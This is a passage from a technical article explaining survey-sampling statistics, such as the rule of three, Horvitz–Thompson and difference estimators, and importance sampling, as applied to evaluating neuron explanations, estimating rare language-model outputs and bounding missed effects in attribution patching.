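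Random text made a poor test because most neurons are rarely active on it. The OpenAI researchers therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones. They found over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, with explanations that scored at least 0.8, and said these explanations account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

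A label can fit all of a neuron's strongest activations and still be wrong about the weak ones. It can also fit a lot of text on which the neuron is inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the second problem with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The test pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. "Animal" fits all three, so it scores 100% on them, the same as "pet". Only the other three pictures, where the neuron is inactive, can show that "animal" is too broad.

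The same paper bases two tests of scoring methods on this. Both start with a correct label and change which inputs are marked as fitting it. The first test unmarks a random half of those inputs, and the second marks enough random extra inputs to double the total. A good score should fall in both cases. The researchers tried 18 scoring methods on real neurons from vision and language models. Scoring only the active inputs never detected the extra inputs, while correlation across all inputs detected them for 99.9% of neurons. Correlation on a top-and-random sample, made up of 25 of the inputs with the strongest activations and 25 random ones, detected them for only 60%.

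Five of the 18 methods passed both tests, including the F1 score, which is high only if a label fits most of the active inputs and few of the inactive ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already audited the GPT-2 XL explanations, and some with very high top-and-random scores had relatively low F1 scores. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the difference to the sampling.

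In survey terms, a top-and-random sample has unequal inclusion probabilities and no weights to correct for them. In the version tested, half the sample came from the top 0.2% of inputs, so those inputs accounted for half the score. Weighting would remove this bias, but the estimate for the other 99.8% would then depend on 25 random inputs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a laboratory has 10 million tokens of text and a feature labelled "legal contracts".

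| | Fits the label | Does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Feature silent | 500 | 9,998,500 | 9,999,000 |

The label's precision, the share of active tokens that fit it, is 80%. Its recall is the share of fitting tokens on which the feature is active, which is 800 / 1,300, or 61.5%. (Oikarinen and colleagues use these two names the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation.)

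Precision is easy to measure because the laboratory can read all 1,000 active tokens in context. Recall depends on the 500 fitting tokens among almost 10 million silent ones. If the laboratory reads 500 random silent tokens, it should expect to find 0.025 that fit, and it has a 97.5% chance of finding none. It would then estimate recall at 100%.

A confidence bound shows how little this sample says about recall. If the true rate of an event is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

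$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996. If no events occur in *n* draws, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For 500 draws the bound is 0.6%. Since 0.6% of 9,999,000 is about 60,000 tokens, recall could be as low as 800 / 60,800, or 1.3%, even though the laboratory's estimate is 100%.

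To estimate the number of missed tokens to within about 20%, the laboratory would need to find roughly 100 of them, which would mean reading around two million randomly drawn tokens.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

A better plan is to sample more heavily where fitting tokens are likely to be, then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a small language model reads all the silent tokens and flags 20,000 that might fit the label, including 450 of the 500 that do. People then read 2,000 random flagged tokens and 1,000 random unflagged ones. The inclusion probability is 1/10 for a flagged token and about 1/9,979 for an unflagged one.

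These are two strata sampled at different rates, but the correction also works when every unit has its own probability. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952. Let *y*<sub>i</sub> be the value of unit *i* (here 1 if the token fits and 0 if not), *π*<sub>i</sub> its inclusion probability and *s* the sample. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the population total is

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

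A unit with one chance in ten of entering the sample counts ten times, to make up for similar units that the sample missed. To see that the estimate is unbiased, let *Z*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if unit *i* enters the sample and 0 otherwise. Its average over all possible samples is *π*<sub>i</sub>, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{T}] = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}\,\mathbb{E}[Z_i] = \sum_i y_i$$

where the sums run over the whole population. The argument doesn't require the small model to be accurate. It requires only that every inclusion probability is known and above zero.

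The laboratory's sample will contain about 45 fitting tokens from the flagged group, and each counts as 10, so the estimate will be about 450. The unflagged group holds another 50 fitting tokens, but there is a 99.5% chance that none of them enters the sample. If one does, it counts as 9,979 and the estimate rises above 10,000. The average estimate over all possible samples is exactly 500, but the laboratory will almost always get one near 450.

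The standard error estimated from a typical sample is also far too small. The estimate is about 63, which gives a 95% interval for recall of roughly 58% to 71%. The true standard error is about 709, and nearly all of it comes from tokens that a typical sample doesn't include.

The interval contains the true recall only because the small model flagged most of the fitting tokens. By the rule of three, if people find no fitting tokens in a sample of 1,000 unflagged ones, the unflagged group could still contain up to 30,000, which would put recall below 3%. Flagging therefore greatly improves the estimate but barely strengthens the guarantee. To rule out more than 500 missed tokens in the unflagged group, people would have to read about 60,000 of its tokens and find none that fit.

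### Basu's elephants

In 1971 the statistician Debabrata Basu illustrated the effect of tiny inclusion probabilities with a story. A circus owner needs to know the total weight of 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. One elephant, Sambo, was of average weight when the herd was last weighed, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not a random sample. They compromise on a random draw that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900.

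The draw picks Sambo, as expected. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is then Sambo's weight times 100/99, barely more than the weight of one elephant. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the largest of the herd, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimator is unbiased, but no possible draw gives a sensible estimate.

Basu concluded that selection probabilities should not affect the analysis once the data have been collected. Survey statisticians replied that the sampling plan was at fault. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator works well when inclusion probabilities are roughly proportional to the values, because every *y*<sub>i</sub>/*π*<sub>i</sub> is then about the same size. The owner had old weights for the whole herd and could have used them to set the probabilities. Instead, the plan gave an average elephant almost 5,000 times the chance of a heavier one.

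Jaroslav Hájek, who commented on Basu's paper, suggested a change to the estimator as well. If the population size *N* is known, the statistician can divide by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat{T}_{\text{Hájek}} = N \, \frac{\sum_{i \in s} y_i / \pi_i}{\sum_{i \in s} 1/\pi_i}$$

With one elephant in the sample, the sampling weights cancel and the estimate is 50 times that elephant's weight, whichever elephant is drawn. This estimator is a ratio of two estimates, so it is no longer exactly unbiased, but the bias usually shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

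Dividing by the sum of the sampling weights would not have protected the laboratory's estimate from the 50 unflagged tokens. Their selection probabilities are far too small for their values, as Jumbo's was, and the laboratory has no earlier measurements, like the elephants' old body weights, that would reveal the mismatch.

### Choosing what to draw

Importance sampling extends this weighting to repeated draws from a probability distribution, including one that covers more prompts than anybody could list. Suppose a researcher wants the average of some score *h*(*x*) over prompts that occur with probability *p*(*x*). For a circuit's failure rate, *h* is 1 when the circuit fails and 0 otherwise. The researcher draws prompts from another distribution *q*, called the proposal, under which the informative cases are more common. Multiplying and dividing by *q* leaves the target unchanged:

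$$\theta = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x), \qquad \hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The estimate is unbiased as long as *q* gives some probability to every prompt that contributes to the average. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_x \frac{h(x)^2\, p(x)^2}{q(x)} - \theta^2\right]$$

Only the sum depends on *q*. It is the average, over draws from *q*, of the square of |*h*|*p*/*q*. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so

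$$\sum_x \frac{h(x)^2\, p(x)^2}{q(x)} \;\ge\; \left(\sum_x |h(x)|\,p(x)\right)^2$$

The two sides are equal when |*h*|*p*/*q* is the same for every draw. The best proposal is therefore

$$q^*(x) \propto |h(x)|\,p(x)$$

The optimal proposal distribution draws each prompt in proportion to its probability times the size of its score *h*. If *h* is never negative, every draw gives an estimate of exactly *θ*, the mean score, so the variance is zero. For a failure rate, this proposal would draw only failing prompts. Nobody can build it without already knowing which prompts fail and how often, so researchers approximate it with a proposal that is easier to compute.

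A poor approximation can waste most of the sample. A common check, usually credited to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is the effective sample size. With weights *w*<sub>i</sub> = *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)/*q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, this is *n*. If 999 draws have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, it is about 4, because the single draw dominates the result. A low value is a clear warning, but a high value is less reassuring because the formula uses only the draws that occurred. The weights can be equal even when the proposal almost never samples some kind of failure.

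The standard precaution is to mix in some draws from the original distribution. If a fifth of the proposal is *p* itself, no weight can exceed 5. (Adaptive methods, which revise the proposal as results arrive, rely on similar limits.)

### Cutting the cost of human labels

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used importance sampling to check labels for neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. They wanted to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The activations were easy to compute, but people had to judge whether each photograph contained the concept, such as a ground beetle. With three raters per photograph, rating the whole set would have cost about $600 for one neuron and one label.

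A small uniform sample often contains no beetles, so the researchers used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to help choose which pictures to sample. They sampled each picture with probability roughly proportional to the size of the neuron's activation times the SigLIP score, each measured as a difference from its average. A small constant kept every picture's probability above zero. This follows the formula for the best sampling distribution, with the SigLIP score in place of the unknown human label.

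The first test of the method used ImageNet's own categories as the true labels. In the second, nine paid raters judged each of 300 images for five neurons. In both tests, importance sampling reached about the same error as uniform sampling with a thirtieth of the labels. Sampling by activation alone, with no guide model, did less well but still much better than uniform sampling.

The raters also made mistakes, on about 13% of images. For a concept that appears in one picture in 1,000, a single rater would wrongly mark about 130 pictures for every correct one. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior, the probability that the concept was present before anybody looked. If that probability is 1% and two raters both say yes, the result is

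$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

After two votes in favour, the concept is still more likely absent than present. With a prior of 50%, the same two votes would raise the probability that it is present to 98%.

This step cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five, but only when the prior for each picture came from SigLIP. With the same low prior for every picture, it did about as well as a majority vote. The reduction therefore came mostly from combining SigLIP's predictions with the human ratings. This is riskier than using SigLIP only to choose pictures, because wrong predictions about what the pictures contain can bias the estimate, whereas poor choices of pictures make it less precise.

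Together, the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 150. The main study tested five labelling methods on 100 random neurons in each of two classifiers, for a total of 1,000 neuron-label pairs. With 90 images and two raters per pair, it cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 for the same accuracy without the techniques. The labels were fairly poor. The best method, which fits labels to the whole range of activations, averaged a correlation of 0.21 in one classifier and 0.24 in the other. Two recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because these two methods use only the strongest activations and so produce labels that are too specific.

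The correlation estimate in this study has some bias, even though the underlying weighted averages are unbiased. Its formula divides by the standard deviation of the human labels, which the researchers also estimated from the sample, so it is a ratio of estimates, like Hájek's estimator. The researchers tested their estimates against known correlations, so the reported errors include this bias. However, an interval calculated assuming zero bias could be slightly off-centre.

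The published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), is more cautious. It uses 180 images and three raters per pair, which triples the cost to about $2.16, but its expected error is 20% to 25%, compared with 12% to 16% in the first version. It also draws a fifth of its images uniformly, which reduced the error by around 10%.

Most of the gain from importance sampling came from neurons where SigLIP was already accurate. For about half of the neurons tested, SigLIP identified the concept almost perfectly, and the error was 9% with importance sampling, compared with 68% with uniform sampling. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, the errors were 26.8% and 27.1%, respectively. The paper recommends relying on SigLIP alone when fewer than 100 human ratings per pair are available.

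For language models, the nearest equivalent seems to be *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). It describes an attempt to write explanations that stay valid across a broader set of activating contexts, and it discusses pitfalls in existing scoring methods. The crowdsourcing design should transfer to language models without much trouble. A small language model could replace SigLIP, as in the "legal contracts" example, and the large model's activations would be available for every token. But tokens from the same document would need the correction for clusters, and missed cases would be hardest to find for subtle labels that the small model can't recognise.

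### Rare outputs

Finding the rare prompts that make a model produce a particular output is a similar problem. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a test with checkable answers, using three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or shuffled English words. For each kind, they asked how often a given token would get the model's highest score. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, then chose up to 256 tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

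Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,536 runs. By the rule of three, seeing no events in that many random inputs shows only that the rate is below about 4.6 in 100,000, which is higher than every rate in the test.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The token-gradient method raises the probability of individual tokens that tend to increase the target's score, treating each position separately. The random-walk method changes one token at a time and samples inputs with high target scores more often, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score.

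The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs without finding one that triggers the output. The first fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second records the model's final activations and splits each into a part along a direction that favours the target and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

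The table converts Wu and Hilton's squared errors into a typical factor by which the estimates were too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Token-gradient importance sampling | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

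Importance sampling did best, but even its better version was typically off by a factor of four to six. The token-gradient method got worse as the models got deeper, probably because deeper models depend more on combinations of tokens. Recombining activations was worse than importance sampling even with many more samples, because the two parts it recombines aren't independent.

These figures also make the methods look better than they would in real use. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced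 them. An unbiased method can behave this way because its estimates, like the flagged-token estimate, are usually too low and very occasionally far too high.

Parulekar and Liu propose multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a one-in-a-billion probability might be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate each step's probability. At every step, the algorithm keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, and nudges the copies at random. The nudges follow a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so a poor fit biases the estimate.

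Splitting was more accurate overall than recombining activations when underestimates and overestimates counted equally, though the two tied on the two-layer model. Recombining activations did better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A laboratory that wants to avoid missing a dangerous behaviour might therefore prefer recombining activations, but its estimates are not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

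*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies rare behaviour in larger models. It estimates how often a model's randomly sampled replies to a fixed prompt are harmful. The study tested five models with safety training, including Llama-3.1-8B, on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries.

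They sampled replies from an unsafe version of the same model, made by shifting its activations away from refusal. Both versions assign an exact probability to any reply, so the importance weights are easy to calculate. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

Angell and colleagues left out of the comparison any request for which none of 10,000 direct replies was harmful. For those requests, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, and some of their estimates are far smaller. One request had an estimated probability of a harmful reply of 5 in a trillion, too small to confirm realistically by direct sampling. A harmless-looking rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000, so an accurate estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to another. They also used an AI judge to decide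 which replies were harmful, and any mistakes it made carry over into the estimates.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also studies whole replies. It uses a random walk through possible texts to look for unusually difficult writing from TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and compares the results with 4.2 million directly sampled texts.

When a sample contains none of the worst prompts, researchers have to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce a harmful answer, then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale. They extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within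 a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low.

This is model-based inference. It assumes that the fitted line continues beyond the data and that the larger set comes from the same distribution as the smaller one. Ten points determine the line, so a different sample of 900 prompts could give a noticeably different forecast.

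## Measuring some components and drawing conclusions about all

Nobody can patch every component of a large model, just as nobody can run every prompt. Suppose a laboratory studies 100,000 components on one prompt pair and can patch only 1,000 of them. It might want to know what share of the components change the score by more than a set amount, what the total of all the effects is, or whether it has missed a component with a large effect. A random sample is a good way to estimate the share and the total, but a poor way to find out whether a large effect was missed.

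To estimate a share, such as the fraction of neurons that have one main role, the laboratory can use the same formula as for prompts. A random sample of 738 components is enough for a margin of 5 percentage points.

For the total, it can multiply the sample's average effect by 100,000. This estimate is unbiased, and it is precise if the effects are of similar size. But if ten components account for nearly all of the total, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none of them, and the estimate will then be far too low. (The total here is the sum of the effects of patching one component at a time, which can differ from the effect of patching them all together.)

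A single decisive component would probably not be in the sample. With *n* draws from *N* components, the chance of including it is *n*/*N*, or 1% here, and raising that to 95% would take 95,000 patches. The laboratory therefore needs information about the components outside the sample, which it can get from estimates that require little compute or from runs that patch many components at once.

### What attribution patching misses

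If *a*<sub>i</sub> is component *i*'s value on the clean prompt, *a*<sub>i</sub>′ its value on the corrupted prompt and *L* the score, attribution patching estimates the effect as

$$g_i = (a_i' - a_i) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

where the gradient is the one at the clean prompt. Kramár and colleagues use these estimates as a filter. They patch the components with the largest estimates exactly, which exposes any estimates that were too high. Estimates that are too low are harder to catch, because nobody goes on to patch those components. The paper describes two common causes of these false negatives.

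Saturated attention is one source of error in gradient-based estimates. An attention head computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each earlier token, which sets how much information it takes from that token. As the input for one token changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. For example, if the input is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted prompt, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The slope of the curve at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate of the drop is 0.02, about 45 times too small. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, corrects this error. Doing so for all heads together takes less compute than two forward passes.

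The other cause is cancellation, which can occur when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% would make it −9.9 and the estimated total 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To prevent this, Kramár and his co-authors repeat the gradient calculation once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. They call attribution patching with both remedies AtP*.

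Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain the error more generally. If *δ* is the change in a component's value and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \nabla L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch using only the first-order term. The second-order term depends mostly on how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not on the patched component itself. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect on the Mary and John task but ranked 27th by attribution patching. Adding the second-order term raised it to 12th.

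This correction reduces error much more on some tasks than on others. On the Mary and John task in Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the patch into five steps cut the average error for the five most important heads from 19.8% to 3.5% of the range of true effects. On a factual recall task in the same model, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

An approximate method can take more compute than the exact measurements it replaces. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed several methods on the Mary and John task in Gemma-2-9B. The five-step correction took 169 seconds per layer for 256 neurons, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly took 125 seconds.

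### A bound on the largest missed effect

Better estimates don't guarantee that the remaining false negatives are small, so Kramár and colleagues add a diagnostic based on random sampling. They first set aside the components with the highest AtP* estimates, which they can patch individually, and apply the diagnostic to the rest.

1. Draw a random prompt pair and a random subset of the components, including each component with a small probability *p*, such as 1%.
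2. Patch the whole subset in a single run and record how much the score changes.
3. Repeat this *m* times. For each component, subtract the average change in the runs that left it out from the average change in the runs that included it. The difference estimates that component's effect.
4. Choose a threshold *θ*. For each component, test the hypothesis that the size of its true effect is at least *θ*.
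5. Take the largest p-value from all these tests.
6. Find the smallest *θ* for which the largest p-value is still below 5%. This is a 95% upper bound on the largest effect among the remaining components.

Patching subsets of components is far more efficient than patching components one at a time, because every run provides data about every component. The other components in a subset add noise, but they are equally common in runs with and without the component of interest, so their effects cancel on average.

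The test in step 4 is a one-sided version of Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups have the same variance. With averages *x̄*, standard deviations *s* and numbers of runs *m*, and with plus and minus signs marking the runs with and without the component, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{x}_+ - \bar{x}_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/m_+ + s_-^2/m_-}}$$

A large *t* means the estimated effect is many standard errors below *θ*. The p-value is the chance of getting a *t* at least this large if the true effect were exactly *θ*, so a small p-value is evidence that the true effect is less than *θ*.

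Each of the 100,000 tests can use a 5% cutoff, because the laboratory reports a bound only if every test rejects. Running this many tests would normally require a stricter cutoff, because each test is another chance to report a false finding. For a reported bound to be wrong, some component's true effect must exceed it, and that component's test must have rejected anyway. This happens at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other tests to reject too can't make it more likely. Searching for the smallest *θ* doesn't change this, because a test that rejects one value of *θ* also rejects every larger value.

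The large number of components still raises the bound. Suppose the laboratory does 10,000 runs with *p* at 1%, so each component appears in about 100. If the score changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each estimated effect is about 0.05. For a component with an estimated effect of 0.02, the test rejects any threshold above about 0.10. But among 100,000 estimates, the largest will be around 0.22 by chance, so the bound for the whole set will be about 0.3 even if none of the components has any effect. Halving this bound would take four times as many runs.

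Kramár and his co-authors tested their methods on four models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with fewer forward passes than the alternatives they tried, and AtP* usually improved on it. For the diagnostic, they set aside the top 1,024 components in the largest model. In one case there was a false negative, and the bound came close to its true effect fairly early. In another there was no large false negative, and the bound kept falling with more runs.

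The diagnostic saved the most runs on sets of many prompt pairs, because each run can use a new pair. On those sets, it took far fewer runs than patching 1,024 components on every pair. But the largest set had only 120 pairs, built from six names, and the paper does not rule out that much larger models behave differently.

The bound also applies to the size of a component's average effect, so a head whose positive and negative effects cancel across prompts could pass the diagnostic despite mattering on every prompt.

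Later work has improved the estimates more than the diagnostic, though AtP* can improve the estimates only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues used AtP* to choose which neurons in Gemma-2-9B to patch exactly, the remaining error on the Mary and John task was 1.286% of the total size of the effects, compared with 1.292% for ordinary attribution patching.

### When effects do not add up

The diagnostic assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its components' separate effects. Suppose instead that patching components *i* and *j* together has an extra effect *σ*<sub>ij</sub>. Kramár and colleagues show that the average estimate for component *i* is then

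$$\Delta_i + p \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma_{ij}$$

If a component has a true effect of 0.5 and an extra effect of −0.03 with each of 1,000 others, those extra effects sum to −30. With *p* at 1%, the bias is −0.3 and the average estimate is 0.2. A smaller *p* reduces the bias, but fewer runs then include each component, so the estimates are noisier.

Welch's test also assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed. This is reasonable if each subset contains many components with small effects, but a few components with very large effects would skew the results. Setting aside the components with the highest estimated effects first should help. Kramár and his co-authors inspected their data and found the assumption mostly true, but they suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs instead of assuming a bell curve, may be more reliable.

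A faster search relies even more heavily on additivity. A researcher can divide the components into large groups, patch each group as a whole, and subdivide only the groups with large effects. If only one of 100,000 components had an effect, repeatedly splitting into thirds would find it within 33 runs. But two components with opposite effects could cancel out in the same group, and the researcher would then never subdivide that group.

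Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested additivity in three image classifiers. They set random subsets of 5% or 10% of the components to zero and fitted a linear regression that gives each component a fixed effect. They then used the regression to predict the results of removing new random subsets. The predictions correlated closely with the actual results, and were better than those made by adding up the effects of removing one component at a time. An additive model can therefore work well for typical subsets, but its effects are those of removing a component from a network that is already missing many others. For the largest classifier, the researchers used 200,000 random subsets, more than twice the 82,944 runs needed to remove each component separately.

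Unusual subsets can behave very differently. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, set every combination of them to zero, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
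| All four | 1,585,571 |

The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average loss, so it is a natural scale for adding effects. Adding the four separate effects on this scale predicts a perplexity of 19.6. With *p* at 1%, a random subset would include all four neurons only once in 100 million runs, so the diagnostic would almost certainly pass them. The resulting bound would be correct, because each neuron has a small effect on its own, but it wouldn't limit the combined effect of a group of neurons.

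To find such groups, Qin and colleagues added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set them to zero in that order until the model collapsed.

Across 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. In one 72-billion-parameter model, three neurons out of more than a billion were enough, while setting 1,000 random neurons to zero did only modest damage in models of that size. The number is hard to predict. According to *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), five neurons were enough in one vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7b, but InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, took at least 1,200. A different search order might have found a smaller set.

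### Correcting cheap estimates with a random sample

If the laboratory wants the total effect, it can use exact patches on a random sample to correct the cheap estimates for all components. Let *e*<sub>i</sub> = Δ<sub>i</sub> − *g*<sub>i</sub> be the error of attribution patching for component *i*. The average true effect is the average estimate plus the average error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

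The laboratory already knows the average estimate, because it has one for every component. It only needs to estimate the average error, which it can do by patching a random sample *s* of *n* components:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in s} (\Delta_i - g_i)$$

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and it dates from the 1970s. It is unbiased however poor the cheap estimates are, because the average error in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average error overall. Its variance is

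$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}_{\text{diff}}) = \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S_e^2}{n}$$

where *S*<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of the errors. The spread of the effects themselves no longer matters.

Suppose the estimated effects of the laboratory's 100,000 components add up to 2.0. The laboratory patches 1,000 random components and finds that their true effects exceed the estimates by 0.000005 on average. This difference adds up to 0.5 over all 100,000 components, so the corrected total is 2.5. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.00004, the 95% confidence interval for the total is 2.5 ± 0.25.

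A more general version, the regression estimator, scales the cheap estimates by a factor *β*:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{reg}} = \bar{\Delta}_s + \beta\,(\bar{g} - \bar{g}_s)$$

Here *Δ̄*<sub>s</sub> and *ḡ*<sub>s</sub> are averages over the sample, and *ḡ* is the average over all components. If the sampled components happen to have unusually low estimates, the formula raises the result to compensate. Setting *β* to 1 gives the difference estimator. The variance now depends on the spread of Δ<sub>i</sub> − *βg*<sub>i</sub>, which is

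$$S_\Delta^2 - 2\beta\rho S_\Delta S_g + \beta^2 S_g^2$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the estimates and the true effects. This is smallest when *β* = *ρS*<sub>Δ</sub>/*S*<sub>g</sub>, and it then equals (1 − *ρ*²)*S*<sub>Δ</sub>². With a correlation of 0.9, that is 19% of the original variance, so the laboratory needs about a fifth as many patches as it would without the estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, it still needs 75%.

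The scaling matters when the estimates are too spread out. If their standard deviation is twice that of the true effects, the difference estimator has 1.4 times the variance of a plain random sample, even when the estimates and true effects have a correlation of 0.9. In practice the laboratory has to estimate *β* from its sample, which adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

Machine learning researchers know the same idea from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which combines a model's predictions for many items with accurate labels for a few. The paper acknowledges that its estimator for an average is the difference estimator. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that a later version, PPI++, has the same formula as the regression estimator. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) adds survey weights for samples that don't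 represent everyone equally.

Prediction-powered inference usually treats the unlabelled items as a sample from a larger population, which adds uncertainty about the average prediction. The list of a network's components is complete, so this uncertainty disappears and the design-based variance above applies.

Mozer warns against using a single correction to compare groups. If the laboratory adds the same average error to its estimates for early and late layers, the correction cancels when it subtracts one from the other, leaving the difference between the uncorrected estimates. If attribution patching is too low by 0.3 in early layers and by 0.1 in late ones, the comparison is off by 0.2 however many components the laboratory patches. The laboratory should therefore sample and correct each group separately. Different errors in different layers are a realistic concern, since Zhang and Wang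 found that the second-order term was concentrated in layers 11 to 15 of Pythia-410M.

Using the difference estimator for network components is a direct application of this theory. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar method, GUIDED-AP, that aims to improve the estimate for each component instead of the total. It sorts a layer's neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates and patches eight random neurons from each. It then adds the median error of those 64 neurons to the estimate for every unpatched neuron, and uses another 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. The average error per neuron was 17% to 26% lower in Gemma-2-9B, and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B, than when the same compute was used only on the neurons with the largest estimates.

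The correction's success depended on selecting neurons at random. When the median error came from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings. On the Mary and John task in Gemma-2-9B, it nearly doubled the error.

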